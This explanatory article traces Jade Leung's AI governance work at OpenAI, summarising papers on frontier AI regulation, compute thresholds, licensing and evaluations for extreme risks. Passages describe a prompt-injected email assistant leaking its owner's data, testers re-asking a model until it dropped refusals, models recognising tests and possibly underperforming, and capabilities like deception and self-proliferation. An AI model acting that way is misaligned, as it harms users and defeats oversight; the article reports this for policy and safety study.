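# Jade Leung's governance research at OpenAI, 2021–2023

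## What was Jade Leung's job at OpenAI, and what did she publish there?

Jade Leung is a New Zealander who works on AI governance, which covers the rules, institutions and company practices that decide how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the study of them. From 2021 to October 2023 she worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, first as an adviser and then as its governance lead. She left for the British government, where she became chief technology officer of what is now the AI Security Institute and later the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In September 2026 ministers announced that she would give up both full-time posts and become the institute's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

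Jade Leung joined OpenAI when the regulation of very powerful AI models was still a subject for specialists, and left days before the British government hosted the first global summit on AI safety. She has worked on the subject both at a leading developer and, later, in government. Most of her work at OpenAI was internal, which makes it hard to document. Her name appears on two papers, one early draft and one long list of credits. The only other sources are descriptions of her job, some by her and some by people who had hired her.

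### Background

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) counts norms and institutions, as well as policies, as AI governance. It uses "policymaker" to mean company executives and standards bodies as well as ministers. AI governance includes both an export ban on computer chips and a company's own rule about which tests a model must pass before release.

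Much of the debate during Leung's years at OpenAI concerned foundation models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), which Leung co-wrote, defines these as models trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The usual example is a large language model, which learns by predicting the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text and can then translate, summarise and write computer code. A regulator can write rules for a system that does one thing, such as recommending videos, but a foundation model may end up in products its developer has never heard of, which is one reason to regulate the model as well as its uses. The paper focuses on frontier AI models, which are highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety.

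Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating point operations (FLOP). It depends on the size of the model, the amount of training data and how many times the training process goes over that data. Lawmakers use it as a rough proxy for what a model can do, and this has some mathematical basis. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a curve of the form L(C) = aCᵇ + c to a set of small models, where C is training compute, L is the model's final error at predicting text (in this case OpenAI's own code), and c is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's error, even though the small models had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. However, error at predicting text doesn't directly measure a model's ability to help someone build a weapon, and the report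 acknowledges that certain capabilities remained hard to predict.

In *A Chat With... Dr Jade Leung*, a November 2022 interview with Monk for the New Zealand news outlet Stuff, Leung gave one reason why a company that builds such models would pay people to work out how governments should regulate them. OpenAI's stated mission was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people across most intellectual work, for the benefit of humanity. Leung said this gave the company both a technical goal and a "societal goal", and that she worked on the societal one.

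OpenAI also had more practical reasons to employ governance researchers. A developer needs staff to think through who may test a model before release, when to release it and how much to disclose. Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts try to make the model misbehave, and it then withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing both competition and safety. OpenAI would also be among the first companies bound by any rules for the most capable models, so it has an obvious stake in how those rules turn out. That stake is relevant to anything its staff write about regulation, including the claim by Anderljung, Leung and their co-authors that self-regulation is unlikely to be enough.

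### From Oxford to OpenAI

Leung came to AI governance through international relations. In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) argued that when a technology is both economically pervasive and important to national security, the politics between the state, firms and researchers follow a fairly predictable pattern. She built a model of that pattern, compared it with the American history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, and applied it to AI. She predicted that legislation would increasingly constrain AI firms, that governments would press them to serve defence, that researchers would lose political influence, and that states would take more control through tools such as export controls.

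At least the last of these has held up well. Four years later, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cited American, Japanese and Dutch export controls that kept certain AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. Leung's decision to work as a researcher at OpenAI may fit with her thesis, despite what it said about the future of firms and researchers, because someone who expects the state to tighten its control over AI companies has a good reason to want to be in one when that happens.

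During her doctorate, she helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then based at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and became its first head of research and partnerships. The field was tiny, and in the Future of Life Institute's *Jade Leung*, an undated profile from her GovAI years, she described herself as lucky to be part of "the earliest days of its growth". People connected with her doctorate and GovAI later worked on *Frontier AI Regulation*. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who examined her thesis, is a co-author, listed with an OpenAI affiliation as well as her Toronto ones. The first author, Markus Anderljung, works at GovAI.

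The dates of her OpenAI posts are somewhat uncertain. She started as an adviser in 2021 and became governance lead in June 2022, but the organisations that have published profiles of her do not give either date. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an expert group on the future of AI and has an undated page titled *Jade Leung*. The page lists her as "Governance Lead" at the top and "Governance & Policy Advisor" in the text below, which would fit a promotion after which only part of the page was updated. GovAI's *Jade Leung* gives only the later title. The earliest dated evidence that she held it is the Stuff interview, published on 26 November 2022, four days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Perrigo (2024), in *Jade Leung*, a profile for TIME magazine, says she left in October 2023.

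### The job and the team

In a weekend newspaper interview, Leung told Monk that she led a team whose core mission was to figure out how, if very powerful and general systems do arrive, the world gets there safely, and in a way that is democratic and benefits most people instead of a small minority. She said she spent most of her time on the possibility that AI would stop being a purely economic technology and become something that could compete with human beings in intelligence. She acknowledged that nobody had settled whose values such a system should follow. She also raised what AI might do to weapons and military strategy, and said that steering away from such systems was a big part of governance work. Her account is broad and gives little idea of the team's daily work.

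Her next employer gave a narrower and more useful description. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Frontier AI Taskforce*, a progress report dated 30 October 2023, the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, announced her recruitment and wrote that she had led OpenAI's work on "AGI governance", with a focus on frontier AI regulation, international governance, and safety protocols for coming generations of AI systems. His praise of her as "a leading expert" is less reliable because the report was meant to show how well recruitment was going. The three areas of focus are more reliable because they are specific and OpenAI could easily have contradicted them.

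It is harder to establish who else was on the team. Leung did not name anyone on it to Monk. Hogarth, GovAI and the OECD describe her job without placing the team within OpenAI's policy organisation or explaining how it related to the policy research that Miles Brundage led there. Shared credits give some idea of whom she worked with. Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe are credited alongside her on GPT-4, *Frontier AI Regulation* and the early draft of the compute paper, and Girish Sastry and Richard Ngo on GPT-4 and the draft. These credits show that the four were her colleagues and collaborators, but not that they worked for her. On this evidence, Brundage could have been her manager, her peer or the head of a separate group.

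OpenAI now has a Governance team, which it describes in a job advertisement, *Research Program Manager, Governance*, as helping to shape how the company develops and deploys its models responsibly. The name is not evidence that this team grew out of Leung's.

### What carries her name

Leung's role is best documented for *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023. The paper lists 24 authors and uses stars to show what they contributed. Leung is among the first six, who are listed alphabetically. Three of the six are marked for editing, convening, detailed input and setting the paper's direction. The other three, Anderljung, Leung and O'Keefe, are marked for contributions that included writing and research. So she was one of the three main writers, two of whom worked at OpenAI.

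The authors state that, given the size of the group, being listed does not mean that a person endorses every claim, or that their organisation endorses any. Some of the 24 may have contributed only by giving detailed feedback or attending a workshop on a draft. That can hardly be true of Leung, given the star by her name, so it seems fair to treat the paper's main proposals as ones she was willing to put forward in public. It would not be fair to treat them as OpenAI policy.

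Her other signed paper from the period is *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), on testing models for dangerous abilities. GovAI lists it among her publications, which shows that she is an author but not how much of it she wrote. GovAI also lists a chapter on AI from *Futureproof*, a piece of British policy advice, but gives no date for it and doesn't connect it to OpenAI.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 ends with several pages of credits, sorted by task. Leung appears once, in an alphabetical list of 42 names under "System card & broader impacts analysis". A system card is a developer's account of a model's risks and what it has done about them; GPT-4's covers bias, disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity and the spread of weapons, among other things. OpenAI credits Sandhini Agarwal and Gretchen Krueger as the system card's leads. It does not list Leung among the adversarial testers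 or in the small group, which included O'Keefe, that worked on "acceleration forecasting". So she had some part in analysing GPT-4's risks, but the credits don't specify what she did and aren't enough to call her an author of the system card.

Leung was listed as an author of a draft of "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence", but not of the published paper. Ho and colleagues cited the draft in their July 2023 bibliography with no date or place of publication. They listed ten authors, with Brundage first and Leung eighth. The paper appeared in February 2024 with 19 authors, Sastry first, including all nine of Leung's co-authors from the draft. By then Leung had been a British official for about four months, which is probably why she was not included, though the author list does not explain her absence.

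The published version shows the sort of work she had been involved in, though no one can tell which of its ideas were already in the draft. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, and suppliers can refuse to sell chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. Chips and their output can also be counted, and a handful of companies dominate key steps in making them. Governments could therefore use compute to see who is building what, steer resources towards beneficial projects, and enforce rules. The paper examines mechanisms such as compulsory reports of large training runs, an international register of AI chips, and requiring several parties to consent to a risky training run.

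The authors did not agree on which of these would be desirable, and they discuss the risks at length, including threats to privacy and the concentration of power. The approach also has a built-in weakness, because hardware and algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A threshold that catches only the most capable models today will catch much weaker ones later if nobody changes it, and a dangerous model may eventually fall below it. Small specialised models are already a problem, because some could be dangerous without ever needing much compute. The authors therefore want regulators to leave small-scale computing alone and to revisit the controls periodically.

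### Why so little is signed

Leung's public record from leading a team at OpenAI is short: two papers, a line in the credits and a co-authorship that later disappeared. That is probably normal for this kind of job. A governance lead writes memos for executives, comments on other people's drafts and talks to officials, and companies rarely publish any of that. Safety protocols for unreleased models also involve the kind of details that OpenAI declined to disclose about GPT-4. When the company does publish, it often does so in its own name, and it asks readers to cite the GPT-4 report as "OpenAI (2023)". Convening people, which Anderljung and colleagues counted as a significant contribution to their paper, would normally leave no public record.

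Hogarth named international governance as one of Leung's three areas, but neither of her two papers from 2023 is mainly about it. In July 2023, Ho and colleagues described four possible international bodies for advanced AI. Brundage and Hadfield were the paper's OpenAI-affiliated authors, and Leung is not among the people thanked. The paper also cites OpenAI's own statement on international governance, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which was published under the names of company leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Leung may have drafted parts of that statement, argued against it, or had nothing to do with it.

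## How did she and her co-authors propose to regulate frontier AI?

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, is the fullest public statement of how Leung thought governments should regulate powerful AI. It argues that developers of the most capable models should have to meet safety standards, that governments will have to enforce those standards, and that developers' duties should begin before they release a model. Leung and her co-authors list some of their disagreements among the open questions at the end of the paper.

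### Which models the rules would cover

Leung and her co-authors wanted to regulate models that could have dangerous capabilities, not only those that had already shown them. This was mainly because many of the duties would apply before anyone knew what a model could do. A developer would have to protect the model from thieves during training and test it before release. The dangers they considered included helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. They thought that no model on the market in 2023 had reached that level, but that regulators should assume the next generation might.

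The definition of frontier AI excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones. Researchers had already used a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues left such systems to more targeted laws, partly because it is easier to hold someone liable for deliberately building a model to find poisons than for building a general-purpose model that turns out to be good at finding them.

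Leung and her co-authors acknowledged that their definition was too imprecise for a law. They suggested training compute as a first marker, and gave a figure of 10²⁶ FLOP in a footnote, which was perhaps more than any developer had used by then. They estimated that a training run that large would cost roughly $100 million or more in computing alone. A threshold like this is simple, and a developer knows before training whether the rules will apply. It also applies mostly to companies that can afford to comply. They suggested exempting everything below the threshold, so that universities and small firms would not have to wonder whether the rules applied to them.

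A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues cite, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP set in mid-2023 would have to fall to about 2 × 10²⁴ by late 2026 to keep covering models of the same ability. At 2023 prices, a training run of that size costs around $2 million, which many small companies can afford. The authors proposed a threshold that falls automatically as models improve on standard tests, much as some sums in American law rise with inflation. This would keep the threshold current, but it would gradually cover the small developers it was meant to exempt.

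AI researcher François Chollet was blunter in November 2023, calling compute caps on models pointless and comparing them to limits on the number of transistors in electronics, in remarks Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. He was right that a fixed number would quickly become outdated, but the paper uses compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny and does not propose a maximum size.

Some of the authors preferred a different test, which would cover any attempt to push beyond existing capabilities, for example by using more compute than any system already deployed. This test would keep pace with the field without requiring anyone to judge in advance whether a model is dangerous. But a second company could build an equally dangerous model and escape the rules because it was not the first.

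### Why ordinary rules might not be enough

Many AI laws and proposals regulate the use of AI in sensitive settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought these rules were valuable but insufficient for frontier models, and gave three reasons.

They call the first the unexpected capabilities problem. As developers add compute and data, a model's overall error falls smoothly, but its performance on a particular task can jump. Researchers had reported such jumps in modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. People also find new abilities after release. Telling a language model to reason step by step, or giving it a calculator or a search engine, can improve its answers considerably. These methods don't change the training compute a regulator would have used to classify the model.

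Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo had already argued earlier in 2023 that the jumps are largely a "mirage" produced by all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, which looks like a sudden new skill even though the model improved steadily.

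In Appendix B, Leung and her co-authors reply that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, since a sum is right or wrong and a self-driving car crashes or does not. They add that a smooth measure helps a forecaster only if the forecaster knows beforehand which one to use. This seems a good answer for regulation, because a regulator needs to know when a model will become able to do something harmful, and a smooth curve that researchers identify afterwards gives no warning. The critics' argument does suggest that better measurement could make surprises rarer, and Leung and her co-authors also called for more research on prediction.

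The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably control how a model behaves once people are using it. Users had repeatedly found prompts that got around safety training. Leung and her co-authors also describe an AI email assistant that receives a message with hidden instructions to send out its owner's private data, and follows them. Even a perfectly obedient model could be misused, because the ability to write persuasive text is useful for both office memos and propaganda, and the developer often cannot see which one the user is writing.

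The proliferation problem is that a model's capabilities spread beyond its developer. The best models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. A rich rival can catch up quickly. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and about seven months later Google's DeepMind had developed Gopher, which did better on many tests. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted it on several websites, making it available to anyone with suitable hardware. Leung and her co-authors warned that these examples were not necessarily typical, and estimated that another developer usually takes one to two years to match a new result.

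More recent measurements suggest that the gap is now shorter, at least in cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute tested leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate of the gap, by Lyptus Research, of about 5.7 months. Across AI abilities generally, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of 4 to 8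 months, based on outside data.

This supports what Leung and her co-authors said about proliferation, and if anything they were too cautious. Their figure of one to two years was the time until any developer matched a result, whereas the institute measured the time until a freely downloadable model did. But the institute's figure covers only cybersecurity, the comparison on longer attacks rests on few simulations, and the open models had not yet had to match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

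The same finding is a problem for the paper's proposal, because GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open models in the July tests, come from Chinese companies, which an American or British licence would not bind. The authors had considered the risk that developers would move abroad, and suggested applying the rules to any model people in a country can use, since companies want to keep their customers. That could work for a subscription chatbot, but it is much harder to see how it would work for a model that anyone can download.

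### One model's path through the system

To illustrate the paper's proposals, suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose research assistant with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of compute.

Regulating frontier AI first requires standards for it to meet. Leung and her co-authors wanted AI researchers, safety and ethics experts, academics and consumer representatives to develop these together and update them often, with government support. They hoped that good company practice would become formal standards and eventually law.

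The company would then tell a regulator about the planned training run. Regulators in 2023 knew little about what AI companies were building, so Leung and her co-authors suggested mandatory disclosures, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers. If the country required a licence for development, the company would also have to show that it could protect the model from theft and had assessed the risks of training it. The authors hoped developers would test small versions first to predict what the full model could do, and would avoid jumping too far beyond the largest model already known to be safe.

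The first safety standard is a thorough assessment of what harm the model could do and how reliably it does what its developer and users intend. Because training takes months, the developer would test copies of the model during training and again at the end. A capability counts as dangerous only if it adds to what people could already do. If instructions for a weapon are easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk. The second standard is scrutiny by independent experts, who would need enough time, money and access to test the model properly, and would report to the regulator or publish their results.

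The third standard ties release to the findings. Anderljung and colleagues sketch four outcomes, with an example of each.

| What the assessment finds | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | Release it without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that can digest the scientific literature but has no new insights | Release it, watch it closely and keep the weights from high-risk parties |
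| Severe risks alongside safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict pathogens that escape them | Release it with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers and limits on fine-tuning |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot contain | An assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Keep it secure, do not release it and consider deleting it |

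Suppose the company's assistant can help with vaccines but, for the same reason, could also reveal too much about how pathogens evade them. The company could sell access through its own servers, check customers' identities and ban certain uses. If the law required a deployment licence, the company would have to satisfy the regulator that it had met the standards before selling access.

The fourth standard is monitoring after release. The company would repeat a lighter risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, and before any large update. If customers connected the assistant to laboratory software and it became much more capable, the company would have to reassess it, tighten the safeguards and perhaps withdraw it. The company can tighten safeguards or withdraw the assistant only while it controls every copy. For a model whose risks remain uncertain, Leung and her co-authors suggest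 monitoring it for a period such as 12 months before classing it as safe. If the 4-to-7-month gap between closed and open models in cybersecurity held for other skills, a competitor's open model of similar ability would be available before those 12 months ended.

Leung and her co-authors considered letting companies certify themselves voluntarily, but doubted that this would be enough. A regulator could also name offenders publicly, fine them or shut them out of the market. Licensing would let the regulator prevent a release rather than punish the company afterwards. Aviation, banking and medicine use licences of some kind, and the United States requires special certificates for experimental aircraft, which is a closer parallel to licensing a model's development.

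### The dispute over licensing

Licensing drew the most criticism, although Leung and her co-authors were more tentative about it than critics sometimes implied. They thought it justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They said that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, published the most detailed reply that month, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). The authors had thanked him in their paper for feedback on their ideas. He argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model any more than that of a computer or a pen, so the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the model from the public and offer a restricted service. But people inside the company would still have the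 full model, which they could modify, study and use to build the next one. If AI becomes as powerful as the authors feared, he argued, this would give a few companies enormous power, and everyone else a strong reason to steal or copy what they have. He thought licensing would make this worse by requiring new competitors to ask permission, and that members of the licensing board might become the most powerful people in the world.

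Howard wanted governments to regulate uses instead. Companies would have to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and society would protect the likely targets, such as machines that print DNA. He cited Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who warned that if only a handful of companies could build the best models, everyone would share the same security flaws, and the companies might capture their regulator. He also cited Alex Engler, who likewise wanted to regulate harmful applications and leave open models alone.

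Much of the disagreement is about whether developing a model can itself be dangerous. Howard said it cannot, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Leung and her co-authors pointed out that thieves can take a model before release, and that companies use new models internally while still testing them. Their argument is stronger on this point. If internal use counts as use, even a law about uses has to apply inside the company before release, which is a large part of what they were proposing.

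Howard is more persuasive on open release. Anderljung and colleagues called open release "an important public good" that lowers costs and helps academics hold developers to account, but suggested holding back potentially dangerous models until their developers could show that release was safe. They compared this to security researchers who keep quiet about a software flaw until the manufacturer has fixed it. But an open model may never get an equivalent fix, since anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused the AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, the testers asked again until it complied. For the most dangerous models, a temporary delay could easily become permanent. The delay would still give people time to strengthen their defences, which is how the institute views the gap between open and closed models.

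The authors accepted that licensing could concentrate power and that companies might capture the regulator. They suggested subsidies to help small developers comply, powers to act against abuses of market dominance, outside experts to check the rules, and a waiting period before officials could work for companies they had regulated. These are sensible precautions from other industries, but the paper only lists them, without showing that they would be strong enough. Several authors worked for companies that would probably have obtained licences, so readers had reason to want a fuller argument.

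### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

OpenAI's conduct in Europe added to these suspicions. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Congress to create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. The following month Perrigo (2023) revealed in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that the company had been arguing in Brussels for lighter rules.

European officials were then drafting the AI Act, which puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems. Three OpenAI employees who met them in June 2022 were worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In September the company wrote in a seven-page white paper to officials, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", and asked them to drop an amendment that could have covered tools such as ChatGPT and the image generator Dall-E. The version the European Parliament approved in June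 2023 omitted the amendment and gave foundation models a shorter list of duties. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now summed up OpenAI's position as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that officials had asked for its views, and that both the law and the technology had changed since.

The lobbying does not strictly contradict *Frontier AI Regulation*. GPT-3 was far from dangerous enough to count as a frontier model, and a company can consistently want strict rules for future systems and light ones for its current products. That position is also convenient for the company, because rules on future systems place no burden on it today. Perrigo does not mention Leung, and whether she had any part in the white paper is unknown, so the episode is evidence of what OpenAI wanted in 2022 but not of what she thought.

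### What lawmakers adopted

The 10²⁶ figure soon appeared in government policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more compute than that. Within weeks, a post on Haggstrom's blog (2023) cited the order's threshold as a model for registering training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, passed later that year, uses the same number and counts any later fine-tuning towards it. This deals with a loophole the authors had spotted, in which someone takes an open model from below the threshold and trains it further. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk".

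The shared number does not show that the paper led to these laws. In 2023, 10²⁶ was a round figure just above the largest known training runs, and anyone who wanted to cover the next generation of models might have chosen it.

Governments have been much more willing to require reporting than licensing. SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The EU's law requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks and report serious incidents. Neither law requires a licence to train or release a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with foreign and voluntary rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law.

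The main bills in Congress in 2026 followed the same pattern. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, included transparency duties, independent audits and whistleblower protections. It would also have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). OpenAI published its own blueprint that week, proposing to write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements depend on the developer's size and include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules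 for advanced AI* (2026).

A Senate draft went further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state laws. Of these proposals, this is the closest to the licensing that Leung and her co-authors discussed, although a power to block is weaker than a licence if companies can release a model unless the government objects. In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee during the summer, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none had reached the floor.

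## What did the work ask of AI companies and of international bodies?

A regulator can block unsafe models only if someone can tell which models are unsafe. Leung's other signed paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), proposed a new class of safety tests that developers could use to find out, and explained which decisions should depend on the results. Google DeepMind led the work and employed ten of the 21 authors. Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo were the two from OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic also signed, so people at three competing developers backed the proposals.

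Leung had been working on the subject for some months by then. In February 2023 she, Steven Adler and Anne le Roux organised a one-day workshop on testing for dangerous capabilities, and Shevlane and colleagues thank the participants. The acknowledgement is one of the few public records of the organising work her job presumably involved.

### Two kinds of test

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defined extreme risks as those that could cause harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or political disruption of similar gravity, such as a war between states. Developers already tested their models for bias, falsehoods and toxic language, but very few tests covered harm on this scale.

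A dangerous capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something that could cause extreme harm, and an alignment evaluation measures whether it is inclined to. For example, a model might be able to write code that breaks into a bank's network but never do so unless a user asks.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (Shevlane et al., 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities. Five are ways of gaining power over people or systems: cyberattack, deception, persuasion, political strategy, and acquiring or building weapons. Two others, long-range planning and the ability to build new AI systems, would make many other harms easier. Situational awareness includes the ability to tell training, testing and real use apart. Self-proliferation covers escaping from the system a model runs on, earning money, and using that money to rent computers and run other AI systems. According to the paper,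 the worst cases would probably combine several of these capabilities. A single model would not need them all, because a user, a hired worker or another AI system could supply whatever is missing.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. To release such a model, the developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model will behave as intended.

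This puts the burden of proof on the developer, since nobody has to show that misuse is likely. That seems right, given how often users had already got around safety training. But it also makes the release of the most capable models depend on alignment evaluations, which the authors expected to be the hardest tests to build. For example, a model's answer that it does not object to being shut down is weak evidence about what it would do with a real opportunity to prevent it.

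### What should follow from the results

Like *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper asks developers to test smaller models before a large training run and to keep testing during it. If the results were worrying enough, developers would delay or pause training while they studied the cause, then change the training method or settle for a weaker model. The change would have to fix the underlying problem, because developers can often easily raise a model's test score without making it safer.

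A footnote advises companies to have other projects ready for the chips that a pause would idle, and not to promise customers or investors a specific model by a specific date. This advice may matter as much as the policy itself, because a company with a fixed launch date and an expensive cluster standing idle will find it hard to pause, even if it has promised to.

Test results would also determine whether and how a company releases a model. Shevlane and colleagues suggested a minimum testing period and a gradual release, followed by continued monitoring similar to that in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wanted some tests before internal use, since a coding assistant might insert subtle flaws into the software its own developers write. To secure a dangerous model, a company would have to guard against its staff, outsiders and the model itself, for example by limiting the model's network access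 and requiring two people to authorise any change to the systems it runs on.

The authors also wanted developers to report worrying results to each other and to regulators, and to share their risk assessments before release. Sharing this information can be risky. A company that sees a rival's results may learn that it is behind and cut corners to catch up. The test materials can also be dangerous, because someone could use a dataset of weapons questions to train a model to answer them. As one compromise, the authors suggested that companies report alignment problems promptly, with little detail about how they trained the model, and report dangerous capabilities only once these pass a high threshold.

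### Models that recognise a test

Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that testing has limits. Researchers cannot test for dangers that no one has thought of, and they can overlook a model's abilities, as they did with step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3. There were also few outside auditors in 2023, and good results could create false confidence.

A company could also train a model to pass the tests, much as Volkswagen built cars to pass emissions tests. The paper suggested keeping some tests private to prevent this, but noted that its own advice creates a milder form of the same problem. If developers keep discarding models that fail, they may end up selecting training methods that produce models that only appear safe.

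The most serious limit is that a model with situational awareness could behave well only while someone is testing it. This was mostly a theoretical concern in 2023, but there is now much more evidence for it. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several leading models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. A model's score was the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models had come to distinguish tests from real use more often.

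These results weaken the evidence that a good test score provides, though they do not show that most models behave worse when they think nobody is watching. The rule about assuming misalignment gives some protection, because a developer that follows it will not call a capable model harmless just because it behaved well. But the rule relies on an accurate measure of capability, and a model that recognises a test could also underperform on purpose. The paper recommended extra training to bring out hidden abilities and research into models' internal workings, and both look more important now than they did in 2023.

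### Would safety standards bind the leaders?

Even a reliable test achieves little if every company sets its own pass mark. People around Leung had been interested in common standards for years. In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Cihon proposed international standards as a way to coordinate AI research and development, and thanked Leung, O'Keefe and Anderljung for their help.

On 8 August 2022, O'Keefe published "How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety" on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, where he posts as Cullen. TAI stands for transformative AI, or AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. Leung and Anderljung may have co-written the post, but the forum's list of his posts does not name any co-authors, so it is not safe to count it among Leung's publications.

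The post presented standards as a way to spread good safety practices through the industry and as a step towards regulation. It listed some practices that might be worth standardising and encouraged safety researchers to take part in existing standards bodies, while acknowledging that their time is scarce. It also warned that many of these bodies are not very transparent.

One reader, who had written an earlier report on AI standards, agreed with most of this but pointed out that standards rarely influence the leaders in a field, because the leaders invent the best practices that standards later spread to everyone else. This raises the minimum level of safety, which is valuable in most industries but less helpful if the main danger comes from the most advanced developer. The reader suggested a dedicated standards body of people who care about alignment.

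Another reader was more sceptical, arguing that a developer that wants to be safe will have to go beyond any written standard, so paperwork is a distraction. The reader added that standards might slow careful companies and let a careless one reach AGI first.

A defender of standards replied that the leading companies would face public scrutiny and want to be seen taking part. He or she cited the web's common protocols as an example of successful coordination. The sceptic answered that those protocols had led to countless security flaws, which engineers patched only afterwards. A third reader conceded that standards would not solve alignment, but thought they could steer research, limit AI systems' access to the internet, and give countries a shared basis for monitoring each other.

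Web standards are a poor comparison for AI safety standards. Browser makers have a strong reason to follow the common protocols because a browser that ignores them does not work, whereas an AI company can skip a safety test and still have a product to sell. Seb Krier seems closer to the real difficulty in suggesting research on when and why companies depart from standards. He also asked what the Volkswagen emissions scandal would look like for transformative AI.

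### OpenAI's promises of 2023

On 21 July 2023, OpenAI and six other leading developers made voluntary commitments at the White House without waiting for a standards body. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test new models for biological, chemical and cyber risks, and for the ability to copy themselves. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits.

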